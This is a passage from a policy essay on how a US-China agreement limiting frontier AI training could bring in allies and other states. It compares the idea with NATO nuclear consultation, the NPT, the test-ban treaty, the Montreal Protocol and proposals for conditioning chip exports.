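Consultation is a gentler method. When the United States gave up the multilateral nuclear fleet in 1966, it offered West Germany a permanent seat in NATO's new Nuclear Planning Group, where ministers would discuss how the alliance might use nuclear weapons. Cameron reports that officials called this the "software solution", as opposed to a share in actual missiles. The offer did not satisfy West Germany at once. According to Miller, losing the fleet led West Germany to consider nuclear weapons again, and it did not ratify the NPT until 1975.

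NATO went further in the talks on intermediate-range missiles. In December 1979, the allies agreed to station new American missiles in Europe and set up a Special Consultative Group to follow the negotiations. American officials chaired the group, explained their positions before rounds of talks and reported back afterwards. France stayed out, as it did from the Nuclear Planning Group. The group had no vote on American proposals, but its members could object before the United States presented them to the Soviet Union. In March 1983, after European allies had asked for a more flexible position than the zero option, Reagan offered an interim deal with equal numbers of warheads.

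All five host governments accepted the missiles despite huge protests, and none made a separate arrangement with Moscow. Consultation probably helped, because ministers could defend a policy they had helped to shape. It was not the only reason, since these governments also wanted the missiles as proof that the United States would defend them.

The Americans did not always consult their allies. Paul Nitze explored his "walk in the woods" compromise in 1982 without telling them, and the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, resented learning of it later. At Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan discussed abolishing all ballistic missiles, which would have left Britain without Trident. Margaret Thatcher flew to see him the next month to make sure he would still supply it.

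A similar group for AI could bring together Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and other states that make chips or train large models. It would need France, which may again prefer to stand apart. Taiwan would be harder to include, because Beijing would object to anything that treated Taiwan as a state. Early consultation also gives allies time to stockpile chips. A government that learned in January of a limit starting in December could spend the year buying them.

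### Rules for joining

An agreement can also bring allies in as members. Three treaties show that whether this works depends heavily on the rules for joining and on what countries lose by staying out.

| Treaty | What it needed to take effect | What outsiders lose under it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 others | Some nuclear trade, though little at first | About 190 members, but never India, Israel or Pakistan |
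| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | Ratification by 44 named states | Nothing | More than 175 ratifications, but not in force |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Ratification by 11 states or more with two thirds of world consumption | Trade with members in the controlled chemicals | Every member of the United Nations |

The NPT took effect in 1970 without waiting for France or China, which both joined in 1992. The low threshold for taking effect let the treaty start, but gave the holdouts little reason to join. Cameron cites research showing that members could keep working on civil nuclear projects with non-members, and that Washington was reluctant to cut its help to important holdouts such as Brazil.

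The drafters of the 1996 test ban tried to avoid this problem. Britain, China and Russia wanted the treaty to bind India, Israel and Pakistan, so 44 named states with nuclear reactors all had to ratify it before it could take effect. India objected to being on the list and refused to sign. North Korea and Pakistan have not signed either. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but did not ratify, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

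If a treaty can take effect only after every state on a named list ratifies it, each of those states has a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty names 44. Even if each were 98 per cent likely to ratify, independently of the others, the chance that all would do so is 0.98⁴⁴, or about 41 per cent. The treaty has still had some effect. A worldwide network of sensors monitors for nuclear explosions, and only North Korea openly tested nuclear weapons between 1999 and 2025. But on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force.

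The Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals, once used in refrigerators and aerosols, that destroy the ozone layer. It barred members from importing those chemicals from non-members and later from exporting them to non-members. A country that stayed out could still make the chemicals, but it lost customers and suppliers each time another country joined. Taiwan could not join but followed the limits anyway, partly to avoid the trade bans.

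Besides the penalties, the agreement gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid for their new equipment. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The trade limits made it costly to stay out, but the money probably mattered just as much to China and India. Industry had also found substitutes for many of the chemicals, whereas nobody has yet found a substitute for a frontier model that a government would accept as readily as a new refrigerant.

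### Conditions on chips

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a comparable penalty for AI. Under his "Secure Chips Agreement", a country could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified that it regulated large training runs properly. Suppliers would first register each chip, then audit who held it, and eventually build checks into the hardware. He thinks this could work better than nuclear export controls because many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each item the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

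The penalty would be much stronger if both powers imposed it. Suppose, using invented figures, that an outsider gains 10 units from training whatever models it likes and 25 from importing chips. If only the United States and its allies refuse to sell, and China can replace 70 per cent of the supply, the outsider loses 7.5 units and stays out. If China refuses too, the outsider loses all 25 and does better to join. But if it has already stockpiled enough chips to cover 70 per cent of its needs, it again loses only 7.5 and stays out. China was short of advanced chips in 2026, so it might replace much less than 70 per cent of the supply.

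Leasing chips to allies would help with the stockpiles they build up. American companies would still own the chips they send abroad and could demand them back, much as Washington asked Taiwan to return American plutonium. An ally would immediately see the disadvantage of relying on chips that could be recalled.

Belfield acknowledges that his case weakens if better methods reduce the need for computing power, and they have done so since he wrote in September 2024. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold he expected governments to raise over time. Refusing to supply chips would still slow a newcomer, but an ally that already has a large data centre might have enough computing power.

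### Shared models and parallel declarations

Washington could offer an ally the use of American frontier models in return for not training its own, instead of threatening the ally's supply. It made a similar offer when it promised to protect allies that did not build their own nuclear weapons. But allies would find the new offer hard to believe after the American directive that cut off two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. An ally might insist on keeping a copy of the weights in its own territory, which would give thieves another target and allow the ally to retrain the model.

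Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies train frontier models together in highly secure facilities, and leaves agreements with adversaries to the final phase. A joint project could remove allies' reason for running separate programmes. But Beijing would see it as a single Western programme and would have every reason to count all of it as American.

Allies could also make declarations alongside an agreement between the two powers. The members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group did something similar in January 1978, when each sent the International Atomic Energy Agency a letter adopting the same guidelines. Japan and South Korea could each state that a person will approve any major military operation, in the words Bessent used about Shenzhen. Taiwan could do the same without signing anything. Allies can make such declarations quickly, but they can drop them just as quickly,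 and the declarations provide no inspections. Kohl's promise on the Pershing 1A was firmer than most because he tied it to a treaty with a timetable.

### A two-power core

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China start the agreement and other states join later. The drafters keep the governing council small so that it can change the rules quickly, though they expect to add states with particular leverage over AI. Members would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and the drafters believe that nearly every country would eventually join.

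Tran argues that capable middle powers put off commitments because they do not know whose rules or technology will prevail, and they could lose access to chips or markets by choosing too early. They would gain less by waiting if Washington and Beijing supported the same rules, which is one advantage of such a core over a Western agreement. But both superpowers supported the NPT, and West Germany still took more than five years to ratify it after signing. A similar delay would be a problem for an AI agreement because AI models improve much faster than that.

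### American and Chinese leverage

Each member of such a core would presumably manage its own allies, but some members have far more leverage than others. The United States guarantees the security of Japan, South Korea and most of Europe, and its companies design the chips these allies use, so it can threaten both kinds of loss that Gerzhoy and Lanoszka describe. But most of its allies have elected governments and independent courts, which can make them slow to yield to pressure.

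China accounts for well over 90 per cent of North Korea's recorded trade but has used this economic leverage sparingly. It supported United Nations sanctions after North Korean nuclear tests, yet North Korea still tested six bombs between 2006 and 2017. Beijing has never cut off North Korea's oil supply for long, because the country's collapse could bring refugees and perhaps American troops to the Chinese border. North Korea can exploit that fear and can also turn to Russia.

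Russia depends on China for trade and for electronics that Western sanctions deny it. But Russia has its own nuclear arsenal and does not need Chinese protection, so China cannot use the threat Gerzhoy describes. China also wants Russia as a counterweight to the United States, much as Washington wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union in the 1980s. Chinese companies could refuse to sell Russia chips, but they could not take back the open-weight models it has already downloaded.

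A clause requiring each power to restrain its allies would therefore look equal but require much more of Washington. Beijing would expect Washington to restrain Tokyo, Paris and Seoul, and could answer complaints about North Korea by pointing to decades of failed attempts to restrain Pyongyang. The two powers could instead promise specific steps within their control, such as refusing to supply an ally with chips or ending technical help. Each could then check whether the other had kept its promise, even if the ally carried on.

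### A cartel of two?

One objection to such an agreement is that two governments that lead in AI would be asking everyone else not to catch up. Cameron finds a precedent in the treaties of 1963, 1968 and 1972. He argues that the superpowers used them to contain challenges to their joint dominance, as well as to steady the balance between themselves. The scholar Hedley Bull noticed at the time that the treaties protected "the existing distribution of power", and allies in both blocs noticed too. The NPT of 1968 obliged the nuclear powers only to pursue disarmament, not to achieve any.

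A cap on AI training would be fairer than the NPT in one respect, because it would also bind the two powers, while the NPT let them go on building bombs. But a cap would also preserve their lead, and they would still own most of the world's advanced chips if they later lifted it. Cameron thinks the superpowers' cooperation reduced the danger of war, and he advises today's great powers to consult their allies closely as they cooperate.

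The usual reply to the objection is that allies who take part early have less reason to act alone. The best evidence for this is the contrast between Park, whom Nixon did not consult about China, and West Germany, which got a seat in the Nuclear Planning Group and never built a bomb. The comparison is rough, because the United States was also withdrawing troops from South Korea while keeping hundreds of thousands in West Germany. A seat also does not settle the nuclear question permanently. Payne's *German Nuclear Independence From Washington?* (February 2026) describes a new German debate about having its own nuclear weapons, in which the American commitment to NATO is one of the issues.

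The reply also covers only allies. Consulting Japan and France would do nothing for India or Brazil, which might see a larger cartel. Those governments would want a say in the agreement itself, perhaps a vote on the limit for training runs. Each extra vote would make the limit easier for outsiders to accept, but slower to change when a new training method made it obsolete.
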